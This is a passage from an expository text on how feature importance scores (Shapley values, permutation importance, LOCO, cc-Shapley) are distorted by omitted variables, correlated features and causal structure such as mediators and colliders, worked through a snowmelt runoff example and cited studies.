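The residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted outcomes, are more informative. Plotting them against demand doesn't help here, because in both worlds they are normal, with variance 1.64, and unrelated to demand. But real observations have an order in time or a position in space, and a missing driver often varies smoothly in one or the other.

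Temperature tends to persist from one day to the next. Suppose the part of it that demand doesn't explain has a day-to-day correlation of 0.7, and the noise in both worlds is independent from day to day. The residuals would then have a day-to-day correlation of $0.7\times1.44/1.64\approx0.61$ in the snowmelt world and zero in the direct world.

Geographers apply the same idea to spatial data. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) describes residual spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring places to have similar residuals, as a pattern in the variance that the explanatory variables do not account for.

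Persistent residuals are a reason to look for a missing variable, but they are weak evidence that the scores are biased. Slow groundwater drainage that is unrelated to evaporative demand would also make the residuals persist, but omitting it would not bias the coefficient for demand. The form of the model may also cause the persistence.

Jancauskas, Espinoza-Molina and Garske (2026), in *Confoundry*, encountered this ambiguity in satellite data on the monthly greenness of vegetation across the Iberian Peninsula from 2005 to 2024. At each of 27,050 locations, they fitted a separate model of greenness, precipitation, temperature, potential evaporation and soil moisture at two depths, then tested whether any pattern over time remained in the residuals. When the models used only the previous month's values, the test found a pattern at 76% of locations. The figure fell to 62% with two months of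 past values and 54% with three. Adding a fourth month did not reduce it further.

Part of the original pattern therefore arose because the models' memory was too short. The rest could come from nonlinear or changing relationships, or from missing drivers. Jancauskas and colleagues list irrigation, land management and access to groundwater among the possible influences missing from their data.

Residuals with no visible pattern do not rule out a missing variable. *Toward a diagnostic toolkit for linear models with Gaussian-process distributed random effects* (2018) gives an example in which omitting covariates from a spatial model inflated its estimates of random variation, so their influence looked like noise. One of the covariates had no spatial pattern, and a plot designed to reveal spatial structure did not show that it was missing. An added-variable plot, which compares the residuals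 with the part of a candidate variable that the existing features do not explain, could detect it. But an analyst can draw that plot only for a measured variable.

### When conditions change

The correlation between demand and temperature may not hold everywhere. Suppose the analyst applies the model $0.6x$ in a region where evaporative demand depends mostly on wind and has no correlation with temperature. If the snowmelt equation holds there, the variance of runoff is 5.2 and the model's mean squared error is 6.76, so

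$$R^2=1-\frac{6.76}{5.2}=-0.30.$$

The model is now worse than predicting average runoff every day, which happens once the correlation drops below 0.65. In the direct world, $R^2$ would stay at 0.18, so data from the new region would distinguish the two worlds.

Shapley values would not reveal the failure. Demand still has a coefficient of 0.6, a demand of 1.5 still receives +0.9, and the bar chart is unchanged if demand varies as much as before. Permutation importance does change, but calculating it requires runoff measurements from the new region. Demand's score falls from 0.72 to −1.2 because the model makes smaller errors with shuffled demand values than with the real ones.

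Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show a failure of this kind with US census data. They trained a random forest model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, and deliberately left out education. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated.

To find out why, they compared the model's errors in the two states over the same mix of people, including only the kinds of people common in both. A substantial part of the drop remained, so the relationship between the features and employment differed between the states. After they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

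Cai and colleagues knew what was missing because they had removed it. Someone without that knowledge would have had to guess, since such a change, as Cai and colleagues note, can also come from measurement errors or from changes in people's behaviour. Still, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes how common changed relationships are in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders.

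According to *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022), a single dataset generally cannot show that hidden confounding is absent, but data from many places make a formal test possible. For runoff, the test would be whether evaporative demand on one day helps predict runoff on another day in the same basin, once we know that other day's demand. If temperature is a hidden confounder and some basins are warmer than others, it will help, because high demand on any day suggests a warm basin. Without a hidden confounder, it should not help.

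The test assumes that the causal mechanisms vary independently of one another across basins. It would give wrong answers if, for example, basins with high demand also tended to have soils that respond differently to demand. In simulations, the test was usually right, particularly when the bias was large. A simpler check is whether the estimated effect of demand differs between basins, but Karlsson and Krijthe point out that this works only if the true effect is the same everywhere.

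If the correlation between the model's features and the missing variable is stable across all the places with data, the model's accuracy will not reveal the omission. Even a test that detects the omission does not show how large the bias is, so Donnelly and colleagues compute bounds on importance under an assumed amount of hidden confounding.

### Crediting a variable the model does not use

Conditional Shapley values are a partial exception, because they can give credit to a variable outside the model. Suppose a thermometer record turns up after the analyst has fitted $0.6x$, and temperature joins the list of features to be scored. Knowing only the temperature $z$, we expect demand to be $0.8z$ and the prediction to be $0.48z$. Once demand is known, temperature adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

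$$\phi_Z=0.24z,\qquad \phi_X=0.6x-0.24z.$$

When demand is 1.5 and temperature is 1.2, temperature receives a score of +0.29 and demand receives +0.61. The scores still add up to 0.9, so any credit given to temperature lowers demand's score by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues saw this in their mortality model: when they added body mass index to the list of features, the others became relatively less important, although the model had not changed. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. They also note that TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for tree models, cannot assign importance to a variable outside the model even when it estimates conditional values, because the trees contain no information about that variable's distribution.

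The credit shows that the model's predictions are correlated with temperature, not that temperature affects runoff. If temperature also had a correlation of 0.8 with demand in the direct world, it would receive the same $0.24z$ there despite having no effect. The credit also doesn't correct demand's score, which remains positive when the true contribution is −1.5. An analyst who has a temperature record would do better to refit the model, which gives coefficients of −1 for demand and 2 for temperature in the snowmelt world, and 0.6 and 0 in the direct world.

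Refitting is not always possible. COMPAS, which US courts have used to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is proprietary, and race was not one of its inputs. Mase and colleagues studied its scores for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, using cohort Shapley, a method that needs only the predictions. The value of a set of features is the average prediction among people who resemble the defendant on those features, so adding race narrows the group to people of the same race. Race raised the predicted risk for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White one.

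They also applied the method to the residuals, which reveals more about a missing variable. In the snowmelt example, temperature predicts the residuals with a slope of 0.72 in the snowmelt world and zero in the direct world, though it gets the same credit for the predictions in both. For COMPAS, learning that a defendant was Black lowered the expected residual by 3.6 percentage points on average, and learning that a defendant was White raised it by 5.4. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less often than predicted and White defendants more often.

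Mase and colleagues could calculate this only because the Broward County data included race. But COMPAS was built on more features than those data contain, so some of the credit given to race may belong to inputs missing from the audit.

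## How correlated features split and shift the credit

Correlation among features can distort their scores even when a model includes every important variable. It can also lead an analyst to discard a real driver, which then becomes an omitted variable.

### One prediction, two sets of Shapley values

Suppose a streamflow model receives readings from two rain gauges in neighbouring valleys but uses only the first, so that $f=x_1$. The readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling, and their correlation is 0.8. On a day when both gauges read 1, the prediction is 1 above average. The marginal and conditional value functions give the following predictions:

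| Known readings | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First gauge only | 1 | 1 |
| Second gauge only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only in the third row. The first gauge averages 0 over all days, but 0.8 on days when the second gauge reads 1.

With marginal values, the first gauge adds 1 in either order and the second adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. With conditional values, the first gauge adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.6. The second gauge adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. The second gauge therefore gets 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

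For any linear model with two features rescaled like this, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional value as

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, and the formula for $\phi_2$ swaps the subscripts. The first term is the marginal value. The second moves credit between the features and can change a sign. On the snowmelt day with evaporative demand at 1.5 and temperature at 1.2, the model with both features gives marginal values of −1.5 and +2.4, which match the physical contributions. The conditional values are +0.18 and +0.72. Nothing is missing and the fitted equation is the true one, but demand gets a positive score because high demand suggests a warm day, and warm days bring meltwater.

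### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and argue that the choice between them should depend on the application. Others hold that one of the two is right for every application.

The best argument for marginal values is that the numbers fed into a model cause its prediction. Changing $x_2$ in $f=x_1$ does nothing to the prediction, so $x_2$ should get no credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces the argument to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who say that conditional values confuse association with causation. Rozenfeld shows how this happens. If the first gauge's reading caused the second's, a causal version of the Shapley value would give them 1 and 0. If the second caused the first, it would give 0.2 and 0.8. The conditional values of 0.6 and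 0.4 are the average of these two cases, but neither case is true here, because the same storms fill both gauges.

Chen and colleagues tested the marginal approach on loans from LendingClub, a lending website. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten features to their averages in ranked order. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one. This result is close to guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's marginal value is exactly the amount by which resetting it changes the model's output, but that amount is still what a rejected applicant needs to know.

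Defenders of conditional values argue that marginal values depend on the model's predictions for combinations of inputs that never occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland argued that this can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. Defenders also argue that a scientist rarely cares about one particular model. Many models may fit the data equally well, and which of two correlated features a model uses may be an accident of training.

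A second experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the latter point. They took activity measurements for 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values spread credit across correlated genes and so made up for the lasso's arbitrary choices among them. When the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty encourages correlated features to share the weight, marginal values also spread credit across correlated genes.

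For someone studying a river, either approach can be wrong, because each gives the same scores whichever valley's rain feeds the stream. If rain in the second valley feeds it, and the model uses the first gauge only as a proxy, the conditional value of 0.4 gives the real driver some credit, while the marginal value gives it none. If rain in the first valley feeds the stream, the 0.4 is spurious.

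Conditional values are also hard to compute. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones is typically unknown, so analysts have to approximate it. Chen and colleagues assumed a normal distribution. Researchers also disagree about which version is the usual one. The 2026 paper describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, say that the marginal version is more widely used because sampling from conditional distributions is difficult. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises every paper to state which version it computed.

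### Predictions for impossible inputs

Permutation importance has the same weakness as marginal Shapley values. Shuffling one feature while leaving the others in place creates rows that could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy, which after shuffling has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

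With continuous features, the problem is common even if no combination is strictly impossible. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, the gap between them exceeds three times its standard deviation in about 0.3% of real cases. After shuffling, 34% of the pairs have a gap that large. The model had almost no training data in that region, so its predictions there are extrapolations.

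Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}.$$

They trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 observations at a time. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every type of model, with $x_1$ to $x_5$ roughly tied. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks ranked these two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The rankings for the linear regressions were still correct.

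A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ had no effect, and their correlation was again 0.9, so the data lay in a band along the diagonal of a square. Inside the band, a random forest learned that only $x_1$ mattered. In the empty corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, each tree reuses an average from one end of the band. Some trees use the end where both features are high and others the end where both are low, so the forest's prediction also depends on $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many data points into the empty corners, which changes the predictions and makes $x_2$ look important. Neural networks make less systematic errors, but their predictions vary much more from one trained network to another outside the band than inside it, and this variation inflates the scores.

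A linear regression avoids this problem because it extrapolates along a straight line, and the true relationship in this simulation is linear. Its permutation importance is $2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{var}(X_j)$, regardless of the correlations. Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem that better data or models can at least partly fix, and still prefers marginal values. That is reasonable where gaps in the data come from sparse sampling, but more data can't fill the gaps where a combination is physically impossible, such as deep snow in a heatwave.

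### Shared credit and lost credit

Refitting the model without a feature (LOCO) avoids impossible inputs, but correlation distorts the score in another way. In a linear model, the LOCO score is the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, that is $\beta_j^2(1-\rho^2)$. The table shows three scores for the model $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, each of which is the same for both features. The last column is the Shapley value computed from explained variance.

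| Correlation | Permutation importance | LOCO | Shapley value from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.99 |

Each feature's effect on the outcome is the same in every row. As the correlation rises, LOCO falls almost to zero, as it did for the two barometers. The Shapley value nearly doubles, because correlated features reinforce each other and so increase the total variance to be divided among them.

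Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, examine the extreme case in which all $d$ features are exact copies. Suppose only $X_1$, which has variance 1, affects the outcome, with coefficient $\beta$. Its LOCO importance is zero because any copy can replace it. Its Shapley value, computed from predictive accuracy, is $\beta^2/d$, or a twentieth of the total credit when $d = 20$, because $X_1$ improves accuracy only when it is the first feature added.

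The reverse also happens. If $X_1$ has no effect and each of the other copies has coefficient $\gamma$, LOCO is again zero, but $X_1$ gets an equal share of the explained variance, $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$. With ten features and $\gamma=1$, that is 8.1 for a feature the outcome does not depend on. (The paper prints $\gamma^2d^2$, which would be more than the total available.)

Some statisticians recommend Shapley values for correlated data because they divide the credit among the correlated features, whereas LOCO gives each of them zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that this solves the problem, since an equal division doesn't show which feature matters. Their earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), proposed a corrected score, the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others. In a linear model with features of variance 1, this score equals $\beta_j^2$.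 But estimating it requires predictions for combinations of features that the data do not contain, which brings back the extrapolation problem.

### Equally accurate models with different rankings

An importance score can describe a model correctly and still be a poor guide to the world if an equally accurate model would rank the features differently. The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one. Correlation between features enlarges this set. If two thermometers agree almost perfectly, a model can use either one or any mixture of the two.

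Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured the effects of correlation using synthetic maps of sea surface temperature. Each map had 460 ocean grid cells, with correlations between cells copied from real observations. The outcome was a sum of 460 separate functions, one per cell, so the researchers knew each cell's true contribution. They generated datasets of 1,000 to 1,000,000 maps at each of nine correlation strengths and trained ten neural networks on each dataset, varying only the random starting weights. For all 360 networks, they compared the scores from SHAP and two gradient methods with the true contributions.

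Stronger correlation did not reduce the agreement between the scores and the truth on average. With 1,000 maps, average agreement rose at first, probably because smoother maps made prediction easier. But the spread widened sharply, with some maps of scores close to the truth and others far from it. With 1,000,000 maps, nearly all the networks learned the right function and the spread almost disappeared.

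Krell and colleagues concluded that the networks had mostly learned different functions, and that the scores described each network fairly accurately. Two checks support this. Tests of how well the scores matched each network's own behaviour gave similar results at every level of correlation. Running SHAP on blocks of neighbouring cells also gave almost the same results as adding up the scores of the individual cells. Scoring two-by-two blocks instead of single cells brought the scores much closer to the truth, so much of the disagreement was about which of several adjacent cells should get the credit.

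The more closely the ten networks' scores matched one another, the closer they also tended to be to the truth. That holds only if the networks have the right inputs. Ten snowmelt models without temperature would all have a coefficient of +0.6 for evaporative demand, so their agreement would not indicate accuracy.

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino report a larger loss of accuracy. They simulated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features each, one with independent features and one with correlated ones. The outcome was a linear combination of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model (a sequence of small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones) and a neural network. They applied SHAP, permutation importance and two other popular methods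 to each model, and compared the resulting rankings of the top ten features with the true order. They repeated the process 500 times.

With independent features, the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders was close to 1. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had a negative one. In many runs, one of the three strongest drivers dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. This happened even though the features were only modestly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and only a few strong correlations, and many environmental datasets are more correlated than that.

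The two studies measured accuracy differently, which may explain why only one found that it fell on average. Krell and colleagues compared whole maps, so giving credit to a neighbouring cell lowered the score only slightly. Cickovic and Serafino compared the ranking of individual features, where a small shift in credit can swap two features. The range of 0.3 to 0.8 also covers very different models. Hooker and Mentch's formula implies that correlation alone should hardly affect permutation importance in a linear regression fitted to this much data, at least when the features have similar variances.

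### A theorem about rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. They define three properties that a feature ranking might have:

- **Faithful:** if a model's score for one feature is higher than its score for another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
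- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Suppose one model gives a higher score to feature $j$ and another gives a higher score to feature $k$. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful at once. The authors checked the proof and many related results in the proof assistant Lean.

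The argument assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that ranks the first feature higher and another that ranks the second higher. Caraker and colleagues show that this assumption holds when the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the prediction error unchanged, and when the type of model and the training procedure treat both features the same way. The theorem does not apply if training always produces the same model.

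Correlation alone does not rule out a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. In the snowmelt example, any linear model with coefficients of equal size for demand and temperature would have a mean squared error of at least 1.1, compared with 0.2 for the best model, so all the accurate linear models rank temperature first. The theorem applies most directly to near-duplicates, such as two thermometers in the same valley.

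When two features are interchangeable, their order in the ranking is random, so two independently trained models will disagree about it half the time if neither model produces a tie. Gradient boosting makes one feature look clearly more important, because the feature used in the first tree gets credit for most of the shared signal, leaving little for the other in later trees. In an idealised version of this process, the favoured feature's score is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, or 5.3 times at a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. In simulations at that correlation, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

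Their remedy is to train many models with different random seeds and average the scores. On artificial data with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced how often two correlated features swapped order, from 16–19% to 3–4%. Averaging leaves interchangeable features roughly tied, so it gives up completeness. Other researchers instead report the range of a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set. A tie between two thermometers is a fair result, but it doesn't show which of them, if either, measures the temperature that melts the snow.

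### From a low score to an omitted variable

Scientists often use importance scores to shorten a list of features before fitting a final model, which can remove a real driver when features are correlated. Suppose five thermometers in the snowmelt basin give identical readings, and an analyst fits an elastic net with a very light penalty. The model splits temperature's coefficient of 2 equally, so each thermometer gets 0.4, while evaporative demand's coefficient stays at −1. The mean absolute marginal Shapley values are 0.80 for demand and 0.32 for each thermometer. Together the thermometers still have twice demand's score, but each one ranks below demand in the bar chart.

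If the analyst drops every feature whose importance score is less than half the highest, this removes all five thermometers, and the model omits temperature even though the data included it. The refitted model contains only demand, and its coefficient of +0.6 has the same wrong sign as when nobody had measured temperature.

LOCO would not help, since it gives each thermometer a score of exactly zero. Removing the features one after another and refitting each time would help, because once four thermometers are gone, the last one has the full coefficient of 2. Adding up the scores of related features before comparing them would also help. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting scores for groups of features for this reason, though they note that choosing the groups can be a research task in itself.

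The choice of score can also affect which features are kept. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low when they retrained the model on the shuffled data before measuring the loss of accuracy. They warn that someone selecting features by the ordinary score might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

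A high Shapley value also does not prove that a feature is needed. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and $X_3$ affects the outcome. Once $X_3$ is in the model, the other two add nothing. But if $X_1$ has variance 1 and each step adds independent noise with variance 1, the Shapley values computed from explained variance are 0.33 for $X_1$, 0.83 for $X_2$ and 1.83 for $X_3$. Keeping the features with the highest Shapley values does not always give the best subset.

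A score of exactly zero might seem safe to act on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that it is not, at least for marginal SHAP values averaged over the data in the usual way. Their counterexample uses data points on a ring, but four points are enough to show the problem. Suppose the data consist of $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, all equally common, and the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-4x_2^2).$$

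At all four points, the prediction equals $x_1$. At $(1,0)$, the average prediction is 0 if we know nothing or only $x_2$. If we know only $x_1=1$, the marginal value function averages $f(1,0)=1$ with $f(1,1)=f(1,-1)=-3$, which gives −1. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(-1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.$$

It is also zero at the other three points. All the credit goes to $x_2$, although $x_1$ alone can reproduce every prediction on the data. Extrapolation is again the cause, because the value of −3 comes from points such as $(1,1)$ that never occur.

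Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a simple repair, which is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, so the average includes the impossible combinations too. This raises the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ in the four-point example from 0 to 0.5. They proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination the shuffling could produce, the model does not depend on that feature at any of them, including the real data points.

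The guarantee is weaker for scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the predictions lie between 0 and 1, the model has $d$ features, and one feature's mean absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function that does not use the feature reproduces the model's predictions with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. A similar bound, with an extra error term, holds for the approximate values that Kernel SHAP computes.

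With ten features and a score of 0.001, the bound is 0.1. Since a constant prediction of 0.5 never has a mean squared error above 0.25, the bound is useful only if the score is below 0.0025. The bound is also an average over shuffled data, so the error on real data could be larger. The five thermometers would not qualify, because their scores are far too high. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the method as a way to make a common practice valid, not as a first choice for selecting features.

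The theorem only justifies leaving a feature out of a function that imitates the fitted model, and the fitted model may already have ignored a real driver. In the rain gauge example, $f=x_1$, so the second gauge has a SHAP value of exactly zero on shuffled data, and dropping it changes no prediction. But if rain in the second valley feeds the stream, dropping that gauge removes the only direct measurement of the driver and leaves the first gauge as its proxy.

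## Why a high score does not show that a feature is a cause

Recording every variable that affects the outcome would remove omitted-variable bias, but importance scores would still not rank the causes. A feature can improve predictions without affecting the outcome, for example because the outcome affects it. To recognise such cases, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects.

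### Effects of the outcome

Suppose the snowmelt model includes both evaporative demand $X$ and temperature $Z$, and the analyst adds the water level $H$ at a gauge downstream. Runoff $Y$ raises the water level, but the level has no effect on runoff:

$$Y=-X+2Z+\varepsilon,\qquad H=Y+u,\qquad \mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)=0.2,\quad \mathrm{var}(u)=0.05.$$

Demand and temperature together predict runoff with an error variance of 0.2, while the gauge reads it with an error variance of only 0.05. The best prediction therefore gives the gauge a weight of $0.2/(0.2+0.05)=0.8$:

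$$f=-0.2X+0.4Z+0.8H.$$

The mean absolute marginal Shapley values are 0.91 for the water level, 0.32 for temperature and 0.16 for demand. No variable is missing and no model could predict better, yet the water level has no influence on runoff, and the coefficients of the two real causes are a fifth of their true effects. LOCO scores, which come from refitting the model without each feature, are even more lopsided, at 0.16 for the water level, 0.009 for temperature and 0.006 for demand.

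In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) found the same pattern in 10,000 simulated observations of nine variables. One of the eight features was an effect of the outcome, equal to half its value plus a little noise. In a random forest, that feature received nearly all the SHAP credit. In a neural network, it shared the credit with the outcome's two direct causes.

### Mediators

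A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. In Vowels's simulation, $X$ affects the outcome only through $D$:

$$X\to D\to Y,\qquad D=-2X+\text{noise},\qquad Y=2K-D+\text{noise}.$$

Raising $X$ by one unit lowers $D$ by 2, which raises $Y$ by 2. $X$ also has a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. But $X$ adds no information to a model that already includes $D$, and $X$ looked unimportant in the linear regression, the forest and the network when all eight features were available.

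The ranking changed when Vowels removed $D$ and the effect of the outcome. The regression and the network then ranked $X$ highly, while the forest assigned most of the importance to another effect of $D$. An epidemiologist who saw only the first ranking might dismiss a real risk factor because the data also included the mechanism through which it acts.

### Colliders

A collider is a variable that two others affect. Once we know its value, learning about one of its causes changes what we should expect of the other. Suppose rain $X$ raises the runoff $Y$ from a hillside, and the river level $H$ depends both on that runoff and on rain that reaches the river by other routes:

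$$X\to Y,\qquad X\to H\leftarrow Y,\qquad Y=X+\varepsilon,\qquad H=Y+X+u.$$

With the same noise variances as before, the best prediction of the hillside's runoff is

$$f=-0.6X+0.8H.$$

Rain gets a negative coefficient although its true effect is +1. At a given river level, heavier rain means more of the water came by other routes and less from the hillside.

In a simulation in *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two blood sugar readings. On its own, a high BMI predicts a higher risk of diabetes. But in a model that includes the sugar readings, BMI's Shapley values make a high BMI appear to protect against the disease, because both readings are colliders.

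### Suppressors

A suppressor has no relationship with the outcome but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood test. The glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average), $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but a doctor needs to know about the breakfast to interpret the reading. If $G$ is 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% for a patient who ate 20 units of carbohydrate and about 3% for one who ate 60, because the larger breakfast explains much of the high reading.

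On the log-odds scale, the best model is $0.4G-0.16C$ plus a constant. The marginal Shapley value of carbohydrate is therefore $-0.16\,(C-60)$, or −6.4 for a breakfast with 100 units, which could be misread as showing that one large meal makes diabetes less likely. Here glucose is the collider and carbohydrate is the suppressor, which is why Martin and Haufe treat collider bias and suppression as two aspects of the same problem.

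### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe's remedy, causal-context Shapley or cc-Shapley, changes what it means to know the other features. They start from a Shapley value for the best possible predictor, which for carbohydrate is

$$\phi(C)=\tfrac12\bigl(E[Y\mid C]-E[Y]\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(E[Y\mid C,G]-E[Y\mid G]\bigr).$$

The first difference is zero because breakfast alone reveals nothing about diabetes. The second is negative for a large breakfast. cc-Shapley replaces "the glucose reading was $G$" by "someone set the glucose level to $G$", written $do(G)$:

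$$\phi_{cc}(C)=\tfrac12\bigl(E[Y\mid C]-E[Y]\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(E[Y\mid C,do(G)]-E[Y\mid do(G)]\bigr).$$

When someone sets the glucose level, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing the breakfast then again gives no information about diabetes, so carbohydrate scores zero. Setting carbohydrate is equivalent to observing it because nothing in the graph affects it, so glucose is still credited with the more precise diagnosis that knowing the breakfast allows. In the BMI example, the same change restores the positive association between BMI and diabetes.

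Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and checked how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature to the model. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its single-feature value, but setting it did not.

In a test on real data, a model predicted the level of the protein PKA from seven other proteins in a widely used dataset of cell measurements. Considered alone, high levels of the protein PKC go with slightly higher PKA. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or negative, but cc-Shapley preserved the slight positive association. For another protein, P38, many high readings had negative ordinary Shapley values, and cc-Shapley again stayed closer to the single-feature result. Nobody knows the true importance of these proteins, so the comparison shows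 that the choice of method affects the result, but it is weaker evidence about which result is right.

The method needs a causal graph. Martin and Haufe used a published graph for the proteins and an algorithm that inferred the graph from the data for the random systems. Such inference is possible for linear systems whose noise is not normally distributed. They also assume that there are no hidden confounders. In the snowmelt example without temperature, demand is the only feature, so there is no context to set, and its cc-Shapley value is still the misleading $0.6x$.

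A high cc-Shapley value is not evidence that a feature causes the outcome, even when the causal graph is complete. In the breakfast example, glucose scores highly although it is an effect of diabetes. The method removes spurious associations that come from the other features, but by design it counts any association between the scored feature and the outcome, regardless of which causes the other. Unlike ordinary Shapley values, the scores also don't add up to the prediction, and computing them exactly requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a context.

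### Shapley values and the Markov boundary

The Markov boundary of an outcome is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for prediction. If the data contain every relevant variable and the statistical dependencies match the causal graph, the boundary consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. In the breakfast example, the boundary contains glucose and carbohydrate, neither of which causes diabetes. So even a score that identified the boundary perfectly would not show which features are causes.

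Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove that Shapley values computed from accuracy do not reliably identify the boundary either. In one of their examples, three independent causes determine the outcome $T$ and another variable $S$:

$$T=A+B+C+\text{noise},\qquad S=A+B+C+\text{separate noise}.$$

We can think of $T$ and $S$ as the flows of two neighbouring streams that drain the same three valleys. All the causes and noise terms have the same variance. $S$ neither affects $T$ nor depends on it, and adds no information about $T$ once the three causes are known. But $S$ alone explains 56% of the variance in $T$, while each cause alone explains 25%. The Shapley values are 0.255 for $S$ and 0.165 for each cause. The marginal Shapley value of $S$ for the best linear model would be zero, because that model does not use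 $S$.

Another of their examples reverses the usual fate of a mediated cause. $C$ affects $A$ and $B$, which are the only direct causes of $T$:

$$C\to A\to T,\qquad C\to B\to T.$$

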